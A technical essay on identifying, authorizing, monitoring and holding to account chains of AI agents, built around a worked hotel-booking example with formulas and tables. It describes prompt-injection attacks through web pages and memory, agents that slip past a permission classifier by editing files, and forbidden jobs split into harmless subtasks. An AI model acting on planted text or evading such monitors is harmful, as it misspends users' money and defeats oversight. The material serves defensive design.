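In SPKI a principal is a key, and the key speaks for its keyholder, the person or other entity that controls the private key. Ellison and colleagues write that this control "is assumed in all cases". In designing SAFE, a system for linking certificates, Cao and colleagues also presume that principals run only trustworthy programs and that each program signs with its operator's key.

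People fit these assumptions imperfectly, since a manager can lend her key or change her mind. But she can't be in two places at once, and on Monday she is recognisably the person who left on Friday. Agents need not be like this:

- **Copying:** B is slow, so its operator starts a second B from the same saved state, with the same key. A shared counter still holds their spending to $1,200, because it counts by grant. But if one copy reads a malicious page, the service can't block that copy without blocking the other.
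- **Resuming from memory:** B saves its notes and shuts down, and a new process loads them the next day. If the notes contain planted text, the new process may be misled from the start. Issuing a new key wouldn't help, because the problem is in the notes.
- **Changing the model:** The operator replaces B's model. The key and the credentials still work, but test results for the old model may not hold for the new one.
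- **Changing the prompt:** The OpenID Foundation (2026) warned that two agents on the same model can behave in fundamentally different ways if their contexts differ, and that current systems have no standard way to represent this. An attacker can exploit the gap by reusing a trusted agent's identity in an untrusted context.

In all four cases the credential chain stays valid, as it should, because P gave permission to a key and the key hasn't changed. But the changes make it harder to predict what the holder will do. If B has a new model, forty sensible bookings under B's key are weak evidence that the next one will be sensible.

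### What a credential could name

A credential can name more than a key. Each candidate lets the payment service conclude something different:

| What the credential names | What the service can conclude | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The running instance | two requests came from the same run of B | what B has read between them |
| The model | which published test results are relevant | B's prompt, tools and memory |
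| The configuration: model, prompt, tools and host software | B is set up as it was when somebody tested it | what B has read and remembers |
| The operator | whom to bill, block or sue | almost everything about how B works |

What a key should identify depends on why someone wants to identify the agent. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that internet standards groups have not always distinguished a piece of software from one instance of it. She lists several reasons to identify an agent, including liability, security and better service. These reasons call for different information, and some may not require identifying the agent at all. Stopping one misled copy of B requires identifying that instance, while claiming a refund requires identifying the operator.

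Identification can also expose Alice. If every hotel and airline sees the same identifier, they could combine what they learn about her. In Flanagan's example, an agent looks for a flight that suits its user's medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Using a new key for each trip would reduce this risk, but it would also prevent B from building up a record.

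A blog post from NIST, the US standards institute, recommends that agents have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system operating them. These identify the instance and its operator, but they don't show whose authority a request uses. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) points out that an agent may alternate between acting independently and acting for a user. The service needs the credential chain to tell which the agent is doing.

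### Three grounds for trusting a program

To judge how B will behave, the service needs evidence about B itself. Schneider, Walsh and Sirer's *Nexus Authorization Logic (NAL)* (2011) extended the logics of "says" and "speaks for" to handle such evidence. In NAL, a decision can depend on where a program came from, on what a mechanical analysis of it found, or on trusted software that encloses or modifies it.

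*Logical Attestation* (Sirer, de Bruijn and colleagues) describes Nexus, an operating system built on this logic, and calls the three grounds axiomatic, analytic and synthetic. In one example, a program tries to open a sensitive file, and the file's owner requires evidence that the program won't leak the contents to the disk or the network. A company the owner trusts could vouch for the program's hash, and Nexus could confirm that the running process has that hash. This ground is axiomatic because the owner accepts the company's word.

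For the analytic ground, a separate program, the analyser, examines which processes can send messages to which. If no path leads from the process to the disk or the network, the analyser signs a statement confirming this, and the owner doesn't need an opinion of the program's author. A sandbox is an example of the synthetic ground, because it makes a program safe to run by restricting what the program can do.

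The three grounds differ in how well they suit an AI agent. Somebody can vouch for the hash of B's model. A matching hash shows that the host loaded the file that person examined, because changing even one of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) would change the hash. But it doesn't establish anything about how the model behaves. Sirer and colleagues made this criticism of hashes for ordinary programs whose behaviour depends on their inputs, and a language model is an extreme case. If B's operator rents the model from another company, the operator may never have the weights, and the service then has to take that company's word for which model ran.

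So far, analysis works on the software around the model but not on the model itself. Nobody can examine a large model's weights and prove that it will never choose the wrong hotel. But an analyser could establish that S, the searcher, has no connection to the payment service, and that result would hold whatever model S used and whatever S read. The synthetic ground is similar because its evidence concerns the enclosing software, which can be short and fixed.

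Sirer and colleagues also warn that a credential about a program's state can become false while others still rely on it. Their example is a statement that a user has filled less than 80% of her storage quota. The statement "B has read no outside pages" could likewise be true at 16:00 and false at 16:05.

Nexus can identify a configuration and an instance together. It has one key for a version of the operating system and another for each time the machine starts, and a process's full name includes both. A security chip withholds the first key from any modified version of the operating system. If an agent's host did the same, Alice could grant permission to a tested configuration and revoke it for one faulty run. The Coalition for Secure AI's *agentic identity and access control* (2026) recommends a similar approach, in which each agent has a short-lived identity tied to the signature of its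 current code and model, and verifiers recheck it at every critical operation. Rechecking would reveal that a model had been replaced, but not that B had read a page since the last check.

### What a test result can support

A testing laboratory could sign a statement about B's configuration. Suppose it plants malicious text in 1,000 simulated bookings, and B never pays the wrong hotel. If the trials are independent, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about

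```
3 / 1,000 = 0.3%
```

That still allows up to 3,000 wrong payments in a million bookings. The figure also applies only to bookings and attacks like those tested, whereas a real attacker can keep changing the text until something works. Mellafe Zuvic's tests showed that the wording of an attack can matter a lot.

A careful credential would therefore read "0 failures in 1,000 trials of this test, with this configuration" rather than "B is safe". The service could then decide whether the test resembled its own situation, and require a new test after any change of model or prompt.

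### Permission composes, but trust in competence doesn't

If Alice gives P permission to spend and P passes some of it to B, the service can intersect the limits to work out what B may spend. Trust doesn't combine in the same way, so Alice trusting P and P trusting B doesn't mean that Alice should trust B.

*Why isn't trust transitive?* (Christianson and Harbison, 1997) rejects this inference. If it were valid, P could add to the parties Alice trusts without her consent, and perhaps without her knowledge. She could no longer control the risks she was taking, or even know what they were.

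*Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) gives an example in which everybody is honest. Bob recommends Carol's garage to a friend because she has always serviced his car superbly. But she did so because she is attracted to Bob, so the friend gets worse service. Similarly, B might recommend H after forty good bookings, although H gave B special treatment because B brings it so much business.

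Christianson distinguishes trust from reliance. Reliance is transitive, so if Alice relies on B and B relies on H, Alice relies on H whether she knows it or not. But she doesn't need to trust H if she can check the result. She can check that a room costs $650, though she may not find out whether it is quiet until she stays there.

Szabo argued that whether trust is transitive always depends on what somebody is being trusted to do. If a server enforces a rule that a credential works only once, trusting Alice to use it only once is the same as trusting Bob to. Similarly, a spending limit passes safely down a chain because the payment service enforces it against whoever asks. Nobody enforces good judgement like this, so Alice can learn little about H's judgement from P's.

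Restrictions that exist only in the agents' instructions depend on every agent that passes them on. Suppose Alice wants to approve the hotel before anyone pays, and each handoff preserves this condition 98% of the time. If the five handoffs from one agent to the next fail independently, the condition survives all of them with probability

```
0.98 x 0.98 x 0.98 x 0.98 x 0.98 = 0.904
```

or about 90%. After twenty handoffs, the figure would be 67%.

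If the agents were copies of one model and all lost the condition in exactly the same cases, the condition would survive five handoffs 98% of the time. Shared mistakes do no extra harm in a chain, where a single failure loses the condition, but they do much more harm when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes.

### Requiring several signatures

SPKI lets an issuer grant a permission to a threshold subject, a list of N keys of which any K must agree. Ellison and colleagues describe each listed key as receiving 1/K of the permission, and the permission takes effect once K of the keys delegate their shares to the same key. They consider threshold subjects especially useful for root keys. For example, Alice could keep three keys on separate devices and require any two, so that losing one device or having it stolen would not be a disaster.

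Separation of duties is a related rule that forbids anyone to complete a sensitive task alone. In SecPAL's example, one bank manager must initiate a payment and another must authorize it.

Both methods assume that the signers don't fail together. Ellison and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe the signers of PGP keys as "(hopefully) independent". PGP is an email encryption program whose users vouch for each other's keys, on the theory that enough signatures would make a key trustworthy because not all the signers would be corrupt.

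Suppose the payment service requires two reviewing agents to sign every payment above $500. If both keys are on one company's computer, a thief can steal them in a single break-in, so the service should require keys from different operators. This protects against theft, but two honest reviewers could still make the same mistake.

Let p be the chance that a reviewer approves a bad payment, and ρ the correlation between the two reviewers' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always err together. Then

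```
chance that both approve = p² + ρ p (1 - p)
```

With p at 8%, the results are:

| Correlation between errors | Bad payments that both approve |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 2.1% |
| 0.56 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 8.0% |

If the errors are independent, the extra signature stops more than 90% of the bad payments that one reviewer would let through. If the errors have a correlation of 0.56, it stops only about 40%.

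### How often models make the same mistake

The value of 0.56 comes from an experiment in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better, for 400 pairs with known answers. On average the models were right 92% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

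Earlier models also shared many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

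One way to express the loss is to estimate how many independent votes would carry as much information as n correlated ones:

```
effective votes = n / (1 + (n - 1) ρ)
```

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to models from seven families that judged how two sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other or contradicted it. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to a panel that checked product data for online shops.

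| Panel | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 judge configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five smaller open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. At that level of correlation, no number of extra judges could provide more than about 2.6 effective votes.

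Difficult questions could produce correlated errors even if the models share no flaw. But differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between Kohli's panel and an independent one, and Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation after adjusting for difficulty. They did not identify the cause. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements.

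Panels can still be useful. The one in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members, and Hossain and colleagues caution that the number of effective votes doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be. The experiments didn't involve approving payments, so the exact figures may not apply to that task.

People also make similar mistakes to one another, though apparently less often than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and cited a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

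### Choosing different reviewers

The evidence is mixed on whether requiring reviewers from different companies would help. In *SynthAVE*, correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, however, it was 0.40 within a company and 0.42 between companies.

Pairing a leading model with a smaller open one reduced the correlation to 0.07. The smaller models were right only 66% of the time, but if these figures applied to payments, such a pair would approve about 3.6% of bad payments, compared with 4.8% for two leading models. The smaller model would also refuse about a third of good payments, so Alice would probably want its refusals to go to a person instead of blocking the payment.

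Software engineers tried a similar remedy decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write their own versions of the same program in the hope that their mistakes will differ. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites experiments showing that separate development doesn't guarantee independent faults, and cautions that agents with different names, providers or prompts may not fail independently either.

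Reviewers may also fail together because they read the same thing. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes counting the smallest number of faults that could reach enough reviewers to approve an action. If five reviewers read the same hotel's page and any three can approve, that number is one, even if each reviewer uses a different model. Adding a sixth reviewer while still requiring three approvals cannot raise the number, because every group of three that could approve before still can.

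He and Yu prove that an unsafe approval needs at least that many faults, provided the designer has listed every cause that could produce a wrong approval. They tested the method in simulations, not with live models. Three copies of one model that use separate sources can score higher than three different models that share a source, but only if the designer's list leaves out faults in the model itself.

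A reviewer could check B's $900 payment against Alice's original request and a map. B would give it only the hotel's address and price. The reviewer would never see the hotel's page, so text planted there could not mislead it directly, and it could see from the map that the hotel was miles from the station.

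## What can be guaranteed whatever the agents do?

A reviewer that checks B's payment against a map makes a wrong booking less likely, but the reviewer is a model too and will sometimes approve one. Suppose B pays the wrong hotel after 1% of the malicious pages it reads, and that these failures are independent. The chance of at least one wrong payment in 200 pages is

```
1 - 0.99^200 = 0.87
```

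or 87%. An attacker needs only one success. If the failures are not independent, because certain pages fool B every time, the attacker can find one of those pages and reuse it. A spending limit is different. If the payment service refuses any request from B above $1,200, it refuses the 200th attempt just as it refused the first.

Safety analysis is used to work out which permissions anyone could ever obtain if untrusted principals do anything the rules allow. Siu and colleagues model an agent's next action as a random draw, with probabilities that depend on the user's prompt, the agent's memory and everything that has happened so far. Safety analysis ignores those probabilities and treats every action the rules allow as possible, so nobody has to predict what an agent will do.

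### Rights that leak

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, gave the problem its classic form. They describe a system as a table called an access matrix, with a row for each subject, such as a process, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. Subjects change the table with commands, which check for certain rights and then add or delete rights, or create or destroy subjects and objects. With this command, an owner lets a friend read a file:

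```
command CONFER_read(owner, friend, file)
    if own in (owner, file)
    then enter read into (friend, file)
end
```

A starting table is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands could put that right in a cell that did not already contain it. Owners can always share their own files, so a useful test removes the subjects the owner trusts and then checks whether the others could still spread the right.

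Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide for every system whether a right can leak. They did so by showing that access rights can imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A line of subjects, each owning the next, represents the machine's tape. The rights each subject holds over itself record the symbol in its part of the tape, and one more right marks the machine's position and state. The commands carry out the machine's steps, and a particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can predict for every machine.

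Some systems can still be checked for safety. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, say the theorem is commonly misread as ruling this out, when it shows only that it is "depressingly easy" to design rules that nobody can analyse. Harrison and colleagues found an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation, but thought such systems too limited to be realistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, corrected an error in the proof of how hard that case is. An algorithm also exists for systems that cannot create new subjects or objects, but it probably needs exponential time, and it doesn't cover orchestrators that start subagents, because each subagent is a new subject.

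Harrison and colleagues left the order of commands open in their 1976 model because accesses and privileges in real systems change in an unpredictable order.

### Take and grant

Other researchers responded to the theorem by fixing a small set of rules that they could analyse. The take-grant model has four:

- **Take:** If x has the "take" right over y, x can copy any right that y holds.
- **Grant:** If x has the "grant" right over y, x can give y any right that x holds.
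- **Create:** x can create a new subject or object and give itself any rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can give up rights.

Bishop (1988) notes in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* that a program can decide, in time proportional to the size of the graph, whether x could ever obtain a given right, even with no limit on how many subjects the others create.

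The analysis can reveal paths that a designer might miss. Suppose P can grant rights to B, but B cannot grant any to P and P cannot take any from B. Rights seem to flow only downwards. But if B has access to a hotel's account, P can still get it with B's help:

1. P creates a mailbox and gives itself the take and grant rights over it.
2. P gives B the grant right over the mailbox.
3. B puts its right to the hotel's account in the mailbox.
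4. P takes the right out.

If take or grant rights connect a group of agents, in either direction, any right one of them holds could spread to all the others.

That result assumes everyone cooperates. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) examines leaks in which the holders of a right never grant it to anyone. A thief can still steal the right if it can obtain the take right over a holder. (An agent that can read the file where another agent stores its tokens has something close to a take right.) The paper allows holders to help the thief in other ways, because someone might trick them into granting it something else, as a prompt injection could do to an agent.

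Snyder also shows how to calculate the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to leak. Even when a leak requires three subjects to act, one malicious page might mislead them all if they are agents running on the same model.

### Who could ever spend Alice's money?

Li, Mitchell and Winsborough (2005), in *Beyond Proof-of-compliance*, brought this kind of analysis to trust management. They used RT, in which a role such as "P.spend" is a set of principals, and only P can sign statements that define it. The delegations for Alice's trip become the following, where "<-" means "includes":

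```
Service.spend  <-  Alice
Service.spend  <-  Alice.spend
Alice.spend    <-  P
Alice.spend    <-  P.spend
P.spend        <-  B
P.spend        <-  B.spend
B.spend        <-  H
```

At present, Alice, P, B and H can spend her money. To find out who else ever could, she has to specify which roles may change. A role is growth-restricted if nobody will add statements to it, and shrink-restricted if nobody will remove any. Suppose the service's role and Alice's are growth-restricted. P and B are agents that might sign anything, so their roles are not. The algorithm then works out the largest membership each role could reach:

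1. P.spend can grow freely, so it could contain anyone.
2. Alice.spend includes P.spend, so it could contain anyone.
3. Service.spend includes Alice.spend, so it could contain anyone.

Anyone could end up able to spend Alice's money. These roles record only who may spend, so her limits of $1,500 and 18:00 would still apply if the service enforced them separately.

Alice can get a better answer by replacing "Alice.spend <- P.spend" with two statements, where ∩ means that a principal must belong to both roles:

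```
Alice.spend     <-  P.spend ∩ Alice.approved
Alice.approved  <-  B
```

If Alice.approved is also growth-restricted, only Alice, P and B can ever spend, whatever P and B sign. H loses access because Alice has not approved it.

Instead of her own list, she could use a trade body's list of accredited agents. That list can grow, so the algorithm would again answer "anyone". A more useful query is whether everyone who spends through P will always be accredited, and the answer is yes. Li and colleagues consider this kind of query, called containment, more natural than asking about named principals, because a company can rarely list everyone who should never have access or everyone it might hire.

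They study six kinds of query:

| Query | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple safety | Could H ever spend? | polynomial time |
| Bounded safety | Will the spenders always be among Alice, P and B? | polynomial time |
| Simple availability | Will Alice always be able to cancel a booking? | polynomial time |
| Liveness | Could there be a time when nobody can spend? | polynomial time |
| Mutual exclusion | Will agents that can read outside pages never be able to pay? | polynomial time |
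| Containment | Will everyone who spends through P always be accredited? | depends on the language |

Finding the largest membership of every role takes time at most proportional to the cube of the policy's size. Checking containment is also fast if policies can only name members and include other roles. It becomes coNP-complete if policies can also intersect roles, as Alice's does, and PSPACE-complete if they can instead use linked names such as "Alice's planner's booker", so no fast method is known for either case. With both features, a program can always find the answer, but it may have to consider policies exponentially larger than the original.

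These problems are easier than the one from 1976 because adding a statement in RT never removes a member from a role. So a program can examine the smallest policy that could arise and simulate the largest, without following every possible sequence of changes. Containment can be much harder because checking these two extremes isn't enough.

Li and colleagues' results apply to AI agents unchanged, because they already allow for P and B signing anything. But a growth restriction assumes that whoever controls the role will not add to its definition. If P has a tool that can edit Alice's list of approved agents, that role is not growth-restricted, and anyone could again become able to spend her money. The analysis must therefore treat every role an agent can edit as unrestricted. Alice should also rerun it before she changes a restricted role herself.

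### Permission and authority

Even a correct bound on an agent's permissions can understate what the agent can cause. Miller and Shapiro define permission as what a program may do directly to the things it can access, and authority as every effect it can cause, including through other programs. In their example, Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not, but she sends him copies of the text, so he has the authority to read it.

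Alan Karp gives a similar example in a discussion begun by Nicol (2026), *Permity*. Only an administrator and a web server have permission to read the file that holds a site's home page, but the server shows the file's contents to anyone who visits. The file is therefore not a safe place for secrets, despite its restrictive permissions.

With AI agents, messages can pass on the power to act as well as information. S cannot spend anything, but it reads web pages and reports to P, which can spend $1,500. If a page can influence S's report, and the report can influence P, the page's author may be able to spend Alice's money:

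| Party | Permission to spend | Authority in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Author of a page that S reads | none | up to $1,500, through S and P |
| S | none | up to $1,500, through P |
| H | up to $700 | up to $1,500, through B and P |

Bishop describes rules for tracing such paths. If S can read a page and write to P, information can flow from the page to P, even though P has no right to read the page. If one agent can write to a shared file and another can read it, information can flow between them. Bishop assumes that whenever information can flow, it has done so. The corresponding assumption for language models is that an agent might act on anything it reads, which gives the following bound:

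```
authority of x  ⊆  permissions of x, and of every agent
                   that text from x could reach
```

This bound is very cautious, because P will ignore most of the malicious text it receives. Miller and Shapiro explain that accounting for some programs' behaviour can give a tighter bound. They criticise thirty years of security research for implicitly treating every program as hostile, and so overlooking programs whose job is to enforce security. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of both kinds of bound.

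Nobody can rely on P's or S's behaviour in this way, but Alice could rely on a short conventional program placed between them. The program might accept only a hotel's identifier, price and distance from the station, and discard everything else S writes. The page's author could still lie about the price, but could no longer send P instructions.

The bound can also change without any change in permissions. Karp points out that if a program changes its behaviour, the authority of everyone who can call it may change too. Giving P a new model could therefore increase or reduce the danger S poses, even if every credential stays the same.

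The simplest protection is to limit what an agent can reach. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) shows that designers can confine an untrusted program in most capability systems, because a program can pass a capability only to something it can already reach. Designers can also give a program only the access its task needs. In Miller and Shapiro's example, the Unix command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives the copying program two file names, and the program needs access to all the user's files to open them. The command "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt" has the same effect, but the shell opens the two files itself, so the program needs no other access. Similarly, an agent's host could give a summarizing agent the text of one document instead of access to a whole folder.

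### Checking every action

A limit on an agent works only if a program outside the model enforces it every time. Security engineers call this complete mediation. Surapani and colleagues apply it to agents by requiring a check at each tool call, instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start.

Khan and Syed guarantee that the permissions an agent can use never exceed those it received, but only if all its requests go through the check. That requirement is hard to meet. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, reports a study of Claude Code in which 36.8% of the actions that changed something bypassed the permission classifier because the agent made them by editing files.

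Several systems try to close such gaps by checking at a lower level. Zhou and Zhang describe ceLLMate, which intercepts a browser's web requests, and AgentBound, which confines the programs that provide tools. Both can catch actions that a check on tool calls would miss. But at that level, a purchase may look like a series of ordinary web requests, so someone has to specify which ones amount to "buy a room".

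Progent checks each tool call and its arguments against a policy, as ScopeGate does, and requires approval before the policy can expand.

Restrictions can still be lost between the policy and the check. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential containing only the permission "may send mail". The mail service checks the credential properly and still delivers the summary to somebody else.

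### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

Checking one action at a time also misses harm that comes from combining actions. In Tallam's example, one agent retrieves a dataset, a second retrieves another, and a third combines them. Each may have permission for its own step, but the combined data may reveal something that neither dataset does alone. Tallam cites a study in which agents with web search linked anonymous interviews to the people who gave them by splitting the work into harmless-looking subtasks. In another study, an attack that split a forbidden job this way succeeded in 71% of tests across 14 business scenarios.

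To prevent this, a monitor needs a record of earlier actions. According to Zhou and Zhang, Bounded Agents keeps a session's history, scope and budgets, and rejects prohibited combinations. Suppose Alice doesn't want her calendar to reach outsiders through a malicious page. The monitor could enforce a rule like this:

| Time | B's action | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 16:00 | reads Alice's calendar | allow |
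| 16:05 | opens a hotel's web page | allow |
| 16:06 | sends the hotel a message | refuse, because B has done both |

B could have taken any of these actions alone. The guarantee depends on the monitor making one decision at a time. If it checked two requests at once, neither would appear in the history used for the other, and both might pass. The history also has to cover all the agents that exchange information. If S reads the calendar and B writes to the hotel, neither agent's own history contains both actions.

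This rule also blocks harmless messages, because a simple history can't show whether the message had anything to do with the calendar. FORGE, the Datalog monitor that tracks what influenced each action, could allow a message that depended on neither the calendar nor the page, as long as FORGE's record was complete. Surapani and colleagues still regard limits on combined actions and enforcement while agents are running as the two main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

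### Following information

Information-flow control attaches restrictions to data and maintains them as programs process it. One kind of label records who may learn the data, and another records how far to trust it. The strongest guarantee is noninterference, which means that changing a secret input cannot change what outsiders see, or that changing an untrusted input cannot change a protected action.

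The Flow-Limited Authorization Model (FLAM), published in 2015, combined information flow control with delegation. It treats statements about who may act for whom as labeled information, so that an untrusted party cannot influence an authorization decision that should not depend on that party.

CaMeL (2025) applies information-flow control to language-model agents. Zhou and Zhang explain that it separates planning from data processing. For Alice's trip, it would work roughly like this:

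1. A model turns Alice's request into a plan: search for hotels, extract their prices and locations, choose one, and pay.
2. Another model reads the web pages and returns only the values the plan needs.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan and records where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks whether the policy allows those values to be used in that way.

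A page that says "send $900 to this account" cannot add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads it. But the page can give a false location, so the plan may choose the wrong hotel. If the policy rejects every payment that depends on a web page, B can't book anything it finds online. If the policy accepts them, Alice may still pay a dishonest hotel. Restricting the form of the data doesn't solve this problem either. Zhou and Zhang point out that a one-word reply to "is this draft approved for external release?" can determine whether confidential material leaves a company.

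Later systems extend the approach. Fides tracks labels throughout the agent's planning and acting, and relies on trusted code around each tool to label the results correctly. Multi-CaMeL passes instructions and tool data between agents through separate channels, so data one agent collects doesn't enter the next planner's instructions. LLMbda, a formal language for describing such agents, has computer-checked proofs of noninterference. These proofs apply to a real agent only to the extent that the agent matches the model.

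### What the guarantees cost

Each guarantee depends on assumptions about the surrounding software and also blocks some legitimate work:

| System | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Legitimate work it may block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | every checked call fits the policy | the policy is correct, and tools do only what it expects | calls the policy's author did not foresee |
| Bounded Agents | accepted actions never form a prohibited combination | the restrictions are adequate, and decisions happen one at a time | harmless actions that match a prohibited combination |
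| FORGE | no action takes effect if the rules deny it | the monitor sees every relevant event and records influences correctly | actions that untrusted text might have influenced but did not |
| CaMeL | untrusted data cannot add steps to the plan, and reaches tools only as the policy allows | the interpreter tracks every dependency, and the release rules are sound | tasks in which the agent must follow instructions it finds in data |

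Under the FORGE policy that reduced prompt injections on AgentDojo, agents also completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Tallam reports that AITH, a delegation protocol, let 79.5% of actions proceed automatically, referred 6.1% to a person and blocked 14.4%. Some of the blocked actions may have been attacks, so the 14.4% does not directly measure lost work. When a task is specific, a system can prevent attacks with little loss of useful work. PAuth, which authorizes one exact task at a time, completed all its harmless test tasks and raised a warning on every injected attack. Tallam also cites a rise in policy compliance from 48% to 93% under a Datalog monitor, but an agent can comply perfectly by doing nothing, so compliance alone is a poor measure of how much work gets done.

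An agent can partly avoid this drawback by choosing a different plan. Zhou and Zhang recommend that a planner first look for an adequate plan within the permissions it already has, and ask for more only if it finds none. If a rule stops B from paying an account number it read on a web page, B could look up the hotel in a directory that Alice trusts. The payment could go ahead under the same rule, and the page could no longer redirect the money to an attacker's account.

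## Who can be held to account for what a chain of agents did?

Limits on payments and plans won't stop every bad payment. Suppose a web page misleads B into making the $900 payment, and every credential is valid. Alice finds out on Saturday and wants her money back. The payment service can identify B's key, but not necessarily the person or organization behind it.

SPKI's designers thought the search for a key holder's name could wait until after wrongdoing. Ellison and colleagues expected that people might want to link a key to its holder "for logging purposes or even for punishment after wrong-doing". Investigators would need these records only in unusual circumstances, so the records could stay offline and needed only to be good enough for lawyers or private detectives.

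This lets someone do harm under one name and start again under another. Ellison and colleagues thought that only identifiers assigned to people for life, probably by governments at birth, could prevent it, and they expected such identifiers to meet strong political opposition in countries such as the United States. B's operator can generate a new key in a fraction of a second, so the records need to link the agent to a person or company that can't disappear so easily.

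Even with a name, Alice has more to find out:

- Tracing: which agents acted, and who runs them?
- Explaining: why did B request the payment, and why did the service allow it?
- Assigning fault: who failed in a duty, and did the failure make a difference?
- Imposing a consequence: who pays, or loses something else, as a result?

In their survey *Accountability in Computing*, Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright (2020) found no agreed definition of "accountability". They arrange the word's different uses in order of time, from preventing a violation, through detecting it, gathering evidence and assigning blame, to punishing it.

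### Proofs as log entries

An ordinary log might record the time, B's key and the amount. Vaughan, Jia and colleagues (2008), in *Evidence-based Audit*, argue that it should also contain the proof that justified the decision. In their design, other programs can reach a protected resource only through a small trusted program, the kernel. A payment would work like this:

1. B's software constructs a proof that the policy permits the payment, and submits it with the request.
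2. The kernel checks the proof and writes it to the log.
3. The kernel makes the payment.
4. The kernel signs a statement of what it did, logs the statement and gives B a copy as a receipt.

Searching for a proof can be complicated, but it happens outside the kernel, so a mistake in the search can't cause an unauthorized payment.

The log can expose bad rules as well as bad requests. In one of Vaughan and colleagues' examples, an administrator mistakenly writes a rule that lets anyone who can read and append to a file also overwrite it. Anyone who exploits the mistake leaves a proof in the log that includes the faulty rule. Another rule lets anyone who can overwrite a file append to it. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the users want, and the administrator can examine the log to see how they use the rule, especially if the log includes failed requests.

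For the $900 payment, the log would contain Alice's grant to P, P's grant to B and the service's own rules. An auditor would see that P limited the amount but not the location. That explains why the service paid, but not why B asked it to, because the proof doesn't mention the web page. To record B's reason, B's host would have to log what the model read, which could expose much more about Alice than the payment does.

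Many agent systems don't keep even the simpler record. According to *Delegation Without Trust*, by default LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and MCP's authorization rules don't provide a complete, tamper-evident log that links each privileged action to a chain of delegations.

### Blame and punishment

Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt (2010), in *Accountability*, define accountability by what a judge can establish. The judge, which may be a program, examines the evidence and issues a verdict. A verdict is a logical formula about who was dishonest, such as:

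```
dishonest(B)  or  (dishonest(P) and dishonest(S))
```

Under the definition of accountability from Kuesters and colleagues, the judge must never blame a party that followed the protocol. Whenever something goes wrong, it must also blame the right parties, as specified by a policy written for that protocol. They prove that verifiability can be treated as a restricted form of accountability. When they applied their definitions to protocols for signing contracts, voting and holding auctions, they found one protocol unusable in practice and proposed a repair.

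*Towards a Formal Model of Accountability* (Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright, 2011) instead defines accountability in terms of punishment. Someone is accountable for obeying a policy if, whenever they violate it, there is some chance that they are, or could be, punished. Punishment leaves the violator worse off than if they had not committed the violation. Unrelated bad luck doesn't count, so B's operator has not been punished if its office floods the next day.

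Under this definition, nobody has to identify the violator. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Someone who bids more than an item is worth to them may win it and pay more than that worth. The rules impose this loss even if nobody notices the dishonest bid. Some critics call this deterrence rather than accountability, since nobody has to explain their conduct.

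The two definitions can give different results for an AI agent. Suppose a judge proves that B broke the protocol, and the payment service revokes B's key. The judge has blamed the right party, but B is no worse off in any way that matters to it, because it owns nothing and its process may already have ended.

It may also be impossible to identify everyone at fault. In *Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting*, Künnemann, Garg and Backes (2021) prove that under realistic assumptions no protocol can identify every party whose deviation caused a violation, because parties can secretly make their behaviour depend on one another's. For instance, the operators of P and B might agree that B will overpay whenever P's message includes a certain innocent phrase. The record would show only B overpaying. Künnemann and colleagues also point out that legal blame requires intent and foreseeability,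 which their definition leaves out.

### PeerReview

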